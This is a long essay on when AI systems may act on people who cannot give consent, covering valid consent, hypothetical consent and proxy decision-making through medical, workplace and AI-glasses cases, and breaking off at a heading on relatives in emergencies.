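# Using AI Where Meaningful Consent Is Impossible

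## What consent does and when it becomes impossible

Consent is permission that one person gives another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Doctors ask for it before they operate, researchers before they enrol someone in a trial, and companies (at least in form) before they collect personal data. Ancient Greek physicians, by contrast, were advised to "conceal most things from the patient". This changed mainly in the twentieth century. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" to research on people. Since the 1970s, according to Nir Eyal's entry *Informed Consent* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised in 2025), bioethicists have written at length about what makes consent valid, and the conditions have grown stricter, especially in medical research.

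AI strains the doctrine of consent because some systems act on people who cannot agree or refuse, and redesigning the consent form will not change that. Before asking what could replace consent in these cases, we need to know what consent does when it works.

### A power over what others may do

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) treats promising and consenting as a kind of everyday magic. A promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, while consent creates a right for somebody else. In Hurd's examples, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake. The bodily movements may be the same whether or not the householder, or the owner of the hand, has agreed.

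Consent is what philosophers call a normative power, which is a power to change what is permissible. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) compares it to promising. If Ann promises to collect Ben from the airport, she takes on a duty to do something that was optional. If she lets Ben into her house, he may now enter because she has waived her right that he stay out.

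In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as setting aside particular obligations, prohibitions and rights "in controlled and specific ways". A patient who agrees to an appendix operation has not agreed to the removal of a kidney, or to being filmed. The ordinary rules against cutting people open and staring at them still apply, except for the operation she agreed to. In their chapter *How to rethink informed consent*, they also object to picturing information as a substance that flows from one party to another, because that picture hides the act of communicating. On their account, consent is something two parties do with each other, so a long disclosure document is not yet consent, even if it contains every relevant fact.

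The waiver account also explains why much of life needs no consent. If no one has a claim against an act, there is nothing to waive. O'Neil (2018) therefore argues in *Consent in Clinical Research* that the main question about low-risk studies is whether they would infringe the subjects' rights without consent. In Eyal's examples, a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without permission seriously wrongs him, but a doctor who checks a mole on his cheek for cancer from across the desk may not wrong him at all.

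The power of consent has limits. Nobody can make it permissible for another person to enslave them. Segal and Wendler argue that consent also cannot make a medical study with a 50% risk of death permissible, however willing the volunteers are. They argue that people would be worse off if their consent could permit such things, because they would very rarely have good reason to give it and would sometimes consent by mistake, with terrible results.

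### The conditions of valid consent

Valid consent is permission from a competent, informed and uncoerced person that makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong them. In *Consent to Sexual Relations* (2003), Wertheimer writes that the important question is whether "yes means yes", not whether "no means no". A word, a nod or a signature is only what Wertheimer calls a token of consent. The token makes the act permissible only if four conditions are met, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

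Capacity comes first, because the other conditions hardly matter without it. The review of Wertheimer's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adapts one of its cases, in which a student drinks several glasses of punch labelled non-alcoholic, not knowing that someone has added vodka. A man who does not notice her state suggests that they go to his room, and they have sex. He has not threatened or deceived her, and she goes along willingly, but her consent is not valid because the alcohol has badly distorted her judgment. The man may not deserve blame, because he acted in good faith, but he still did not have valid consent.

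In many clinical trials, information is the only condition of consent that fails. A competent patient under no pressure signs the form believing that the doctors have picked the best drug for her, when her treatment is chosen at random and may be a placebo. Bioethicists call this mistake the therapeutic misconception, and they disagree about whether it invalidates her consent. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person must be competent, act voluntarily, and understand what she is authorizing. Others whom Eyal discusses think a fair opportunity to understand is sufficient, because an investigator who explained honestly has committed no fraud. The dispute matters less for people who received no explanation, because they meet neither standard.

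A patient's consent is not voluntary if his doctor asks him to join her own study and lets him believe that his care will suffer if he declines, even if he understands the study perfectly. It is harder to say whether consent is also involuntary when someone merely lacks decent alternatives, as when a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by entering an unpleasant trial. Eyal points out that a rich woman can validly agree to a life-saving drug with nasty side effects even though her only alternative is death, so having no good option cannot by itself make consent involuntary. Eyal credits Miller and Wertheimer with the view that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. On this view, a robber who demands your money or your life does that, but the trial does not. Eyal notes that some philosophers still think the man's desperation weakens his consent.

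The last condition is a recognisable act of agreement. Suppose a hospital tests every incoming patient for HIV unless the patient objects. One patient knows this, would be glad of the test, and says nothing. Unless a convention makes silence count as agreement, she has given no sign that anyone could rely on. Hurd would object that consent is a state of mind and needs no visible conduct, whereas Wertheimer holds that a person consents only by expressing agreement. Wertheimer's view is more practical, because a doctor cannot act on a wish that the patient has not shown.

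How strict to make each requirement for valid consent is partly a moral choice. Wertheimer describes a tension between protecting people from acts they have not properly agreed to (their negative autonomy) and letting them make acts permissible when they want to (their positive autonomy). Stricter standards protect negative autonomy but limit positive autonomy. A woman with an intellectual disability whom the law declares incapable of consenting to sex is safer from abuse, but she may also lose any chance of intimacy. Eyal's survey of the field suggests a sliding scale, with more information, capacity and freedom needed as the intervention becomes riskier or more private. Few people think, for example, that a nurse must explain the remote risks of a clean needle.

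### Notice, assent, acquiescence and clicking "accept"

Several practices resemble consent but do less. One is notice, which means telling people that something is happening to them without asking their permission, as when a clinic puts up a poster or sends a letter about a study. In *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025) recommend notice as the default for trials that run under a waiver of consent (a reviewing body's permission to include people without consent from anyone). They think it shows respect and lets people raise worries that the reviewers did not foresee. Notice alone leaves the decision with the researchers, but also allowing people to opt out partly respects their autonomy.

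Assent is the agreement of someone who cannot give full authorization, typically a child. *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert, Eyal and colleagues, 2017) uses assent to distinguish control from authorization. A seven-year-old has some control if she can keep herself out of a study by shaking her head, but her nod does not make it permissible to enrol her.

Acquiescence means only that a person doesn't resist. A patient who sees the needle and silently stretches out an arm has consented, because the gesture has a known meaning in that setting. But a patient who lies still because he is frightened, or because he doesn't know what the nurse is about to do, has only acquiesced.

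Pistilli and Trevelin, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that consent is more than the act of clicking "I agree". The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "a clear affirmative act" that is also freely given, specific and informed. A click supplies the act, but it means little if the person has not understood the terms or cannot do without the service.

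### Four jobs

Bioethicists have usually justified requiring consent by respect for autonomy alone. Dickert and colleagues instead identify seven functions of consent. Four serve the participant, and the others concern public trust, compliance with regulations and the integrity of research. They worry that if autonomy is the only reason for consent, staff may see no reason to involve a patient at all once she cannot decide autonomously. Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, defends the older view and replies that several of these functions are themselves ways of protecting autonomy, so the two accounts support each other. Even if he is right, a substitute for consent may in practice serve one function and not the others. Four of these functions matter most when consent is missing.

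One function of consent, described by Hurd and by Segal and Wendler, is to waive a claim. This function is the hardest to see because consent can be missing without anyone getting hurt. Eyal imagines a surgeon who exploits a patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure. He hardly thwarts her actions, since she is not doing anything at the time. But he wrongs her even if she wakes up in better health, because her body is not his to experiment on.

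Consent also expresses the person's own choice. Dickert and colleagues describe a trial that compares surgery, which often cures but sometimes kills, with a gentler drug that cures fewer people. Medical knowledge cannot settle which gamble suits a particular patient. The choice doesn't have to be good for the patient's health, either. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die as a result, but doctors must still respect the refusal. *Signalling Standards for Progress*, a work on health data law, makes a similar point about information, that consent enables people to use "their" data for purposes they choose themselves.

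Consent also has the more modest function of protecting people from harm. People often know things about themselves that a review committee does not. A participant who hears that an interview will cover past drug use may realise that it would be traumatic for her and decline to take part. But how well consent protects people depends on whether they can judge the risk. Eyal notes that the main danger in research on anonymised health records is a security breach, which few patients can assess. Better security would protect these patients more than asking for their consent.

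The last function of consent is to give people a veto. A person who declines to join a study does not have to give reasons, prove that she understood it, or show that she is competent to decide. Researchers have to anticipate refusals and redesign a study that people would walk out of, so the power to refuse affects how others behave even when nobody uses it. Some political philosophers would call this protection against domination, meaning subjection to another's arbitrary will. That idea is not a full theory of consent, because a doctor supervised too closely to act arbitrarily still needs the patient's permission, but it accurately describes what people lose when nobody has to ask them.

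### Impossible or merely inconvenient

Most of the reasons people give for not asking for consent do not make consent impossible. *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* (Rebers, Aaronson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 115 papers on when researchers may do without it. Some authors argued that asking would spoil the data, for example because people behave differently when they know they are being studied. Others held that it would distress or confuse patients. Authors also complained about slow recruitment, paperwork and cost. They described consent as simply impossible only in emergency research with patients who were comatose, unconscious or sedated.

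Consent is structurally impossible when the situation itself rules it out, so that no amount of time, money or clearer wording would produce valid consent. If any of these would produce it, consent is possible but expensive or badly sought, and the remedy is to spend the money or rewrite the form. Consent is also possible in the spoiled-data cases, since the people in them could give it, but telling them about the study would ruin the study.

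In this test, "more time" means only as much time as the decision can wait. An unconscious patient might well consent next week, but by then the treatment would no longer be of use. Asking earlier does not help either, because, as Rebers and colleagues report, researchers often cannot tell in advance who will have a cardiac arrest. Likewise, money and wording count only as ways to improve how people are asked. If consent would become valid only after someone had rebuilt the whole relationship between the parties, it is impossible within the existing relationship.

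Whether consent is possible also depends on how we describe what people are consenting to. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss a voice actor who records audiobooks for a speech system that could later imitate the actor's voice to make political endorsements or give financial advice. Nobody can list everything such a system might one day say, so even the clearest explanation could not make consent to all of it informed. The actor can give informed consent to audiobooks alone if the company can restrict the system to them. Before declaring consent impossible, one should ask whether a narrower project would make it possible.

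Regulators apply a looser standard. United States rules allow review boards to waive consent where, among other conditions, a study could not "practicably" go ahead without the waiver. O'Rourke and colleagues describe a case in which a board would accept a biased sample, or unreasonable cost and complexity, as grounds for that finding. Those may be fair reasons for a waiver in a study with very low risks, but they do not make consent impossible. The difference matters because an organisation that saves money by not asking has a strong incentive to call consent impossible when it is only impractical.

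### Three cases

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. An AI tool reads her scans and advises the doctors which injury to treat first. She lacks the capacity to consent, so the doctors can neither inform her nor get an answer from her, and her treatment cannot wait until she wakes. Special rules for emergency research exist because of patients in her position. By contrast, a heart-attack patient on the way to an operation may be in no state to weigh up a clinical trial but can still refuse to join one.

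In a warehouse, an AI monitor times a packer's movements and turns them into a daily score. His manager gives him a clear explanation and a consent form. He is competent, understands the form, and signs it, so three of the conditions hold. But he would lose his shifts if he refused, and he cannot pay the rent without them, so his consent is not voluntary. This is true even on the narrow view that Eyal credits to Miller and Wertheimer, if the employer has no right to make the job depend on the score, because the request then unfairly takes away the option of working unscored. A month to think it over or a friendlier form would not remove the threat. A credible guarantee that he would not be penalized for refusing would help, but that means changing the terms on which he works.

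A woman walks into view of a man wearing AI glasses, which film the street and describe it to him. She is competent and under no pressure, but she doesn't know she is being filmed, so she is neither informed nor able to agree. Pistilli and Trevelin make the same point about data that companies collect from the web: people can consent only to uses they are aware of. A small recording light would at best give her notice. The wearer could explain the glasses to one companion over coffee, but not to everyone on a busy pavement, and the camera would already have captured them by the time he began.

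Each of these people lacks a different condition for consent, so an arrangement that suits one may be useless to another. The patient has values but cannot voice them. The packer could say what he thinks of the monitor if it were safe. The passer-by needs only to know what is happening and to have a way of refusing.

### The dilemma

Requiring valid consent for every use of AI that affects someone would rule out some useful systems and deny their benefits to some of the people the rule is meant to protect. An AI tool could never advise on unconscious patients, who may need fast and accurate decisions more than anyone. A blind man could not wear glasses that tell him what is in the street, because he could not get consent from everyone in view. But if the requirement lapses wherever consent is impossible, people can be used for others' purposes without any say, and those least able to object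 are the easiest to use.

O'Rourke and colleagues describe two moral theories at opposite extremes. Strict libertarianism implies that researchers may never waive consent, even for a study with little risk and great social value. Consequentialism implies that they may waive it even for a very dangerous study, if the benefits are large enough and can't be gained any other way. Few people can accept either conclusion. Most research regulations forbid what seems clearly unacceptable and leave the rest to the judgment of committees, rather than adopting either theory.

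The dilemma arises only where the person has a claim that somebody would have to waive. Governments change traffic rules, with large effects on who lives and dies, and nobody thinks that each driver must agree. The passer-by has no claim against an ordinary glance, so it is unclear whether she has one against the glasses. The patient's claim over her own body is much clearer.

Research ethics has already attempted a middle way. For adults who cannot consent and stand to gain nothing from a study, the international guidelines that Segal and Wendler cite allow only minimal risk, or slightly more if the research has compelling social value. The justification is that these people cannot protect their own interests, so others must do it for them. Such a limit serves the protective purpose of consent, and may do so better than a hurried signature. However, it gives nobody a veto and doesn't consider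 what the particular person would have wanted.

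## Hypothetical consent: would the person have agreed?

Hypothetical consent is the claim that someone would have agreed if asked under suitable conditions. Unlike a limit on risk, which protects everyone in the same way whatever they value, it depends on the particular person. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives three examples. A doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient because the patient would have agreed if awake. A man holds a stranger back from an unsafe bridge because they share no language and the stranger would have changed his plans had he known the danger. A theorist defends the authority of the state because citizens would have consented to it had they been rational.

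The conditions in these examples are that the person is awake, informed and rational. Imagining that a patient is awake does not change her values, but imagining that she is rational may replace them with someone else's.

### Three versions

In the individual version, the question is what this person would have said, given her own faith, fears and tastes. The evidence is whatever she has said and done before. Relatives who decide for a patient this way are using substituted judgment, and they can guess wrong.

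In the reasonable-person version, the test is what a sensible person in the same position would say. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal explained that doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent, on the assumption that she would want help, as a reasonable person would. A textbook the judges quote also requires that the patient herself would probably agree.

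The fair-terms version depends on what everyone affected could accept under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents or tastes. T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the act. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts Scanlon's test for artificial agents. When an agent cannot negotiate with the people affected, it checks whether anyone, from their own standpoint, has sufficient reason to reject the principle. The agent can count only reasons that any person in that position would have, so it excludes one pedestrian's peculiar dislike of cameras.

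Different versions of hypothetical consent can give different answers. A reasonable person who is bleeding to death would accept a blood transfusion, while a devout Jehovah's Witness would refuse it. Both could probably accept a rule that doctors give blood unless the patient has refused it.

### From "she would have agreed" to "it is permissible"

For the unconscious patient, the argument runs as follows:

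1. Giving blood to an adult without her consent ordinarily wrongs her.
2. Nobody can ask this patient in time.
3. If she were awake and informed, she would agree.
4. When nobody can ask a person in time, the fact that she would agree makes permissible whatever her actual agreement would have made permissible.
5. So the doctor may give her the blood.

Premise 3 is a factual claim about one person, so evidence can support or undermine it. Philosophers mostly attack premise 4, arguing that consent is a power and has its effect only when somebody uses it. Enoch illustrates this objection by comparing hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which quenches nobody's thirst.

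Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of Rawls, contains the best-known form of the objection. An actual contract is itself a reason to hold the parties to its terms, even if one of them misjudged his interests when he signed. But a hypothetical contract, Dworkin writes, "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday does not entitle me to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Or suppose poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. The player who is winning wants to play on, and the others tell him that he would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Their real argument is that throwing it in is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to it.

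Dworkin does not extend this to the unconscious patient. If the patient would have agreed to a transfusion at the time, he has lost nothing by not being consulted, and the doctor can say so even if the patient later converts to another religion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin objects to using a hypothetical yes against someone who now says no in different circumstances.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, also rejects hypothetical consent as the justification for treatment in the hospital case. A tree has crushed David's leg, he is unconscious, and he will live only if a doctor amputates at once. Thomson argues that his hypothetical consent is neither sufficient nor necessary to make the amputation permissible. A man might agree to have his throat slit because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin, but that would not make it permissible to kill him. If the doctor shook David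 awake, he might refuse because he was in too much pain to think, but this would not show that the doctor must let him die. In Thomson's view, the operation is permissible because it will save him and nothing about him, such as a deep religious objection, outweighs this, and his hypothetical consent is only a by-product of those facts.

A defender can reply that David must be clear-headed in the imagined conversation. Thomson thinks political theorists make this move too often. She answers that once a theorist has imagined away people's confusion and envy, his only way of knowing that they would agree is knowing that the rules benefit them, so he could have argued from the benefit directly.

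### Enoch's reply

Enoch restates this worry as a chain of reasons. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have agreed, and she would have agreed because she wants to live. So it is permissible because she wants to live, and her hypothetical agreement seems to add nothing to the justification.

He accepts the chain but denies that it makes the agreement irrelevant. He compares the agreement to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. Likewise, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in each case, the morally important fact is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

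This reply defeats an argument against hypothetical consent but does not show why hypothetical consent should matter. To explain that, Enoch asks what makes actual consent important and finds two values that usually occur together. One is sovereignty, or having the final say. When his daughter refuses to pass him the salt for the sake of his health, even though he insists, she overrides a decision that belongs to him, although none of his deep commitments depend on salt. The other is nonalienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments.

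He separates them with two unconscious patients, neither of whom would have agreed to a transfusion. One is a woman who rejects transfusions because she is a Christian Scientist, and the other is a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may transfuse the man, but that transfusing the woman is at least more troubling. Neither rationality nor later regret explains the difference, since we can suppose that both patients would drop their objections if they were fully rational, and that both would be glad afterwards. Enoch's explanation is that the man would like to be rid of his fear, whereas the woman's faith is part of who she is.

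Hypothetical consent can therefore matter even though nobody was asked. An unconscious woman isn't making a decision that the doctor could override, but she still has commitments, and he can act in line with them or against them. Hypothetical consent cannot give her the final say, however, which is why Enoch thinks no claim about what someone would have wanted makes sex permissible after that person has said no. He also thinks that a dictatorship whose laws matched all its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship.

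The distinction also explains a puzzle Thomson left unsolved. If David has only a passing interest in Christian Science, a doctor may operate while he is unconscious. But if David is awake and refuses because of that same interest, the doctor must not operate. The interest is too shallow for nonalienation to protect, but a conscious refusal is an exercise of sovereignty, however shallow its grounds.

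### A stranger, a card and a borrowed book

Surgeons treating an unconscious stranger don't know what that particular patient wants. They infer that the patient wants to live because nearly everyone does. Hypothetical consent adds little here to the fact that surgery will help. The Ontario judges thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege than that the patient has given implied consent.

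In June 1979 Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived unconscious at a hospital in Kirkland Lake after a car crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse, in French, saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood "under any circumstances". Dr. David Shulman knew what the card said but gave her blood when her condition worsened, and he refused to stop when her daughter arrived about three hours later and objected. Malette recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and may have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery, and an appeal court upheld the award.

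Shulman argued that the patient might have changed her faith, signed the card under family pressure, or accepted blood if a doctor had explained that she might die. The judges agreed that he could have treated her as an ordinary emergency if he had real evidence against the card, but he had none. Once he knew of her refusal, he could no longer assume that she would consent as a reasonable person would. They were right to reject his argument, because almost any refusal could be set aside by imagining that the person would have changed their mind with enough advice and time.

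If a Jehovah's Witness carries no card refusing blood, the evidence of what she would have chosen is weaker. The English case *Re T* (1992) calls what a patient would have chosen a "speculative answer" that cannot bind the doctor or override a clearly established refusal. The doctor should still weigh it in judging her best interests, so if he learns only that she is a Witness, he would avoid or postpone giving blood. *Rights and Wronging*, a philosophical work on rights, gives hypothetical refusal more weight, putting it before the patient's interests when nobody can reasonably ask her.

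According to the same work, a transfusion is not authorized if the patient is awake and competent and the doctor could easily ask her but doesn't. Even if she would have said yes at once, the doctor has made a decision that was hers to make. Enoch borrows an example from Japa Pallikkathayil of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. He would have agreed, but he also wanted to be asked.

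### The patient, the packer and the passer-by

Hypothetical consent suits the crash patient best. She almost certainly wants the doctors to treat the right injury first, and few people have strong convictions about which software reads a scan. But her hypothetical consent to care does not extend to letting the hospital keep her scans to train a commercial product, which cannot help her that night and can wait until she wakes. And if the tool recommends one risky treatment over another, the doctors need to know how she would weigh the risks, which they cannot learn from her scans.

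The warehouse packer is awake and can give his own opinion, so there is no need to imagine it. His manager might say that he would have accepted the monitor anyway, and may be right, because the packer needs the shifts. Dworkin discusses a poker player who would have given in to a proposal rather than miss the game, and holds that this gives the player no reason to accept it now. The packer's case is worse, because even his actual signature is invalid under that pressure. If we imagine him free to refuse, the pressure is gone, but he might well refuse. The fair-terms version is more useful here. If managers would reject the scoring rule when they might turn out to be packers, that is a strong objection to it. The rule may be fair if they would accept it, but the packer still has not agreed to it.

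The man with AI glasses knows nothing about the woman walking towards him, so he cannot judge what she in particular would have agreed to. A reasonable person in her place probably wouldn't mind if the glasses described the street to a blind wearer and kept nothing, but she might mind very much if they identified her by name or stored her face. The woman may also be hiding from a violent former husband, which the man could not learn from assumptions about reasonable people. At most, hypothetical consent supports a narrow use with strict limits on what the glasses keep.

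### Does it do any work of its own?

The answer depends on the version of hypothetical consent. "A reasonable person would agree" usually means that the act benefits people at an acceptable risk, and "everyone could accept it" means that the terms are fair. These are good reasons, but calling them consent makes it sound as if somebody gave permission. Enoch himself concedes that Thomson's kind of objection has more force when the imagined person must be rational, because we are then asking about good reasons rather than about the person herself.

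The individual version of hypothetical consent matters more, because a person's commitments can conflict with her interests. Malette's card refusing blood would have mattered even if a transfusion was medically best for her. Thomson could answer that the card matters because of the faith itself, with no need to imagine what the patient would have said, and she allows that deeply held beliefs might count in their own right. Enoch tests this with a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if awake, would have panicked and asked for blood. He suspects that both the faith and the likely request matter, but admits that the verdict is unclear. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since on either view doctors must find out what this patient believes.

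### Who does the imagining

An organisation that wants to deploy an AI system has an incentive to conclude that people would accept it, and they are not there to disagree. It also chooses how to describe the system and whose reactions to imagine. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues that a study must defend its rule for who counts as affected, rather than simply count whoever appears in a convenient dataset.

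*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests aligning AI systems with norms that people would hypothetically agree on, partly because people would then need to negotiate far less often and with much less effort. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in an agreement that people have made, but when there is no agreement, the effort saved is the effort of asking people.

AI models can now simulate what people would have agreed to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave four models 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule to help someone, for example by opening the protected file of a collaborator whom nobody could reach. When told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, the models gave nearly perfect answers. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the answer key, and built the hard cases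 so that breaking the rule would benefit everyone. The scores show that the models can follow this style of reasoning, but not whether real owners of protected files would agree, because no owner took part.

Asking real people would be a better check. A deployer could write down its prediction, including who would refuse and why, and then ask people in the same position who would lose nothing by saying no. They would need to know who profits and what happens to the data. Recovered patients could answer for emergency room patients, and packers who have left the firm could answer for those still in the warehouse. Levine and colleagues propose citizens' assemblies and public data collection as sources of human judgment. Approval given afterwards is also evidence, though people who fared badly may never get to answer.

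Surveys of communities can correct a deployer's guess about what most people would accept, but they cannot show whether a particular person would agree. If 95% of pedestrians would accept the glasses, a wearer who passes 1,000 people still films about 50 who would have refused. He cannot tell which 50 unless they have a way to refuse beforehand, as Malette did with her card.

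## Proxy consent: one person deciding for another

Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot decide. Unlike hypothetical consent, it comes from someone who actually answers. If a man is unconscious and needs surgery, his wife can question the surgeon, change her mind, or refuse. But because it is his body, her decision counts only if she has the authority to speak for him and decides by his values or interests rather than her own.

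### Where the authority comes from

A proxy has the clearest authority when appointed by the person they represent. A woman who signs a form naming her sister as her decision-maker has chosen who will decide, and she can change her choice while she is competent. Many people never sign such a form, and then the law usually picks someone. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that most US states direct clinicians to a decision-maker through a standard ranking of relationships.

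Lawmakers may choose relatives as proxies because they usually know the patient best, patients tend to want them involved, and deciding may comfort the family and respect its place in the patient's life. Only the first two reasons rest on the patient's own values and wishes. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, note that many legal systems give relatives no independent claim over a patient's treatment. But *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) reports that over half of the patients studied wanted their families to decide, a preference especially common in Asian populations. If an elderly woman has always left medical decisions to her son, his authority comes largely from her wishes.

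### Known wishes, substituted judgment, best interests

A proxy should first follow any wishes the patient has expressed about the situation, such as Georgette Malette's card refusing blood. If there are none, the proxy uses substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen. If there is too little evidence for that, the proxy uses the best-interests standard, choosing what is best for the patient. A proxy for a newborn can use only the best-interests standard, because a newborn has no past choices or settled values.

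*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right choice. Relatives can misjudge what the patient would have decided, and some reject the moral claim. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, an interview study with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, five said they went by the patient's best interests instead.

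Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that proxies should look for the choice that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have said something else out of panic. Like Enoch, they would not have doctors base an unconscious patient's treatment on that patient's morbid fear of needles.

These rules do not settle every case. Earp and colleagues describe S, a married woman of 26 who suffered severe brain damage from a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and fed through a tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. The hospital can use a legal ranking to decide whose answer to follow, but the ranking is not evidence of what S would have wanted.

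### When the patient can still object

Many patients can decide some things and not others. Suppose a care home wants to install cameras with AI software that detects falls. A resident with dementia cannot follow the explanation, so his daughter signs the form, but every morning he hangs a towel over the lens. His reaction still matters because he has to live under the camera and it upsets him now, whatever he would have thought ten years ago. It may also be evidence of values he has long held. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that clinicians should ask incapacitated patients about their present attitudes, because those attitudes are clues to their earlier wishes and may deserve weight in their own right.

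The weight his objection deserves depends on what he would lose if the home respected it. A proxy can reasonably overrule a confused patient who pulls out the drip treating his pneumonia. Fall detection is less urgent, and the home could check on him more often instead, so his daughter should probably withdraw her permission. If the cameras were there only for research that could not benefit him, his objection should be decisive. Even if he happily assented to the cameras, the home would still need his daughter's permission.

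Staff can also turn to a proxy too soon. *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research* (Mahon, Hays and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 28% of the patients felt they had been able to decide adequately about taking part, despite having a neurological emergency.

### How often proxies are right

Substituted judgment assumes that relatives know what the patient would choose. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues published a systematic review of 16 studies that tested this assumption. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in hypothetical situations where they could no longer decide, then asked each patient's surrogate (the medical term for a proxy) to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and the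 question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stopped. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by patients did not seem to be more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand did not seem to help either. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had heard the patient discuss preferences or values did better. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, which doesn't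 help if their guesses are no more accurate.

An accuracy of 68% can be worse than knowing nothing about the patient. Suppose that 100 patients face the same decision and 70 of them would accept the treatment. A doctor who always answers "yes" is right 70 times, and surrogates who are right 68% of the time do slightly worse. But the two make different mistakes. The surrogates' 68 correct answers might be divided like this:

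| | Right about the 70 who would accept | Right about the 30 who would refuse | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Surrogates | 54 | 14 | 68 |

The doctor treats all 30 refusers against their wishes. The surrogates refuse treatment for 14 of them, but also for 16 patients who wanted it. Which approach is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If the treatment is life-saving, the 16 unwanted deaths weigh heavily against relying on surrogates.

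Statisticians measure this kind of knowledge with kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The surrogates in the example say "yes" 70 times, so chance would produce agreement of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Their kappa is (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24. The "always yes" rule has a kappa of zero. The surrogates therefore know a little about the individual patients, although the rule gets more answers right.

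Real surrogates may know less than this. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about an imagined stroke. Surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always answering "yes" would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. They were also poor at predicting whether patients would join research. Of the 43 patients who would have entered a standard trial, surrogates identified nine. For a second trial, with a more flexible design, their predictions were no better than chance (kappa = −0.02).

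In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tried a more careful rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and do not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier.

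### What remains of the case for proxies

If matching the patient's choice were all that mattered, a rule that predicted that choice more accurately than relatives should replace them. The strongest remaining argument for proxies is that some were appointed by the patient. A woman who names her sister has made a decision, and a hospital overrides it if it replaces the sister with a better predictor. This argument does not cover relatives selected by law. Patients' general wish to involve their families is some reason to let those relatives decide, but that wish may rest on a mistake. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know their preferences.

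Relatives can also supply evidence that no general rule contains. A rule based on what most people want fails patients who want something unusual, and a brother may be the only person who knows that a patient would want every possible treatment. Since relatives often miss such exceptions, doctors should ask the brother what the patient said and when, as well as what he thinks they should do. A relative can also challenge the hospital, for instance by asking why the software recommended one operation over another and insisting on a second opinion. Relatives can do all this even if they are bad at predicting how the patient would answer a questionnaire.

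### Relatives in an emergency

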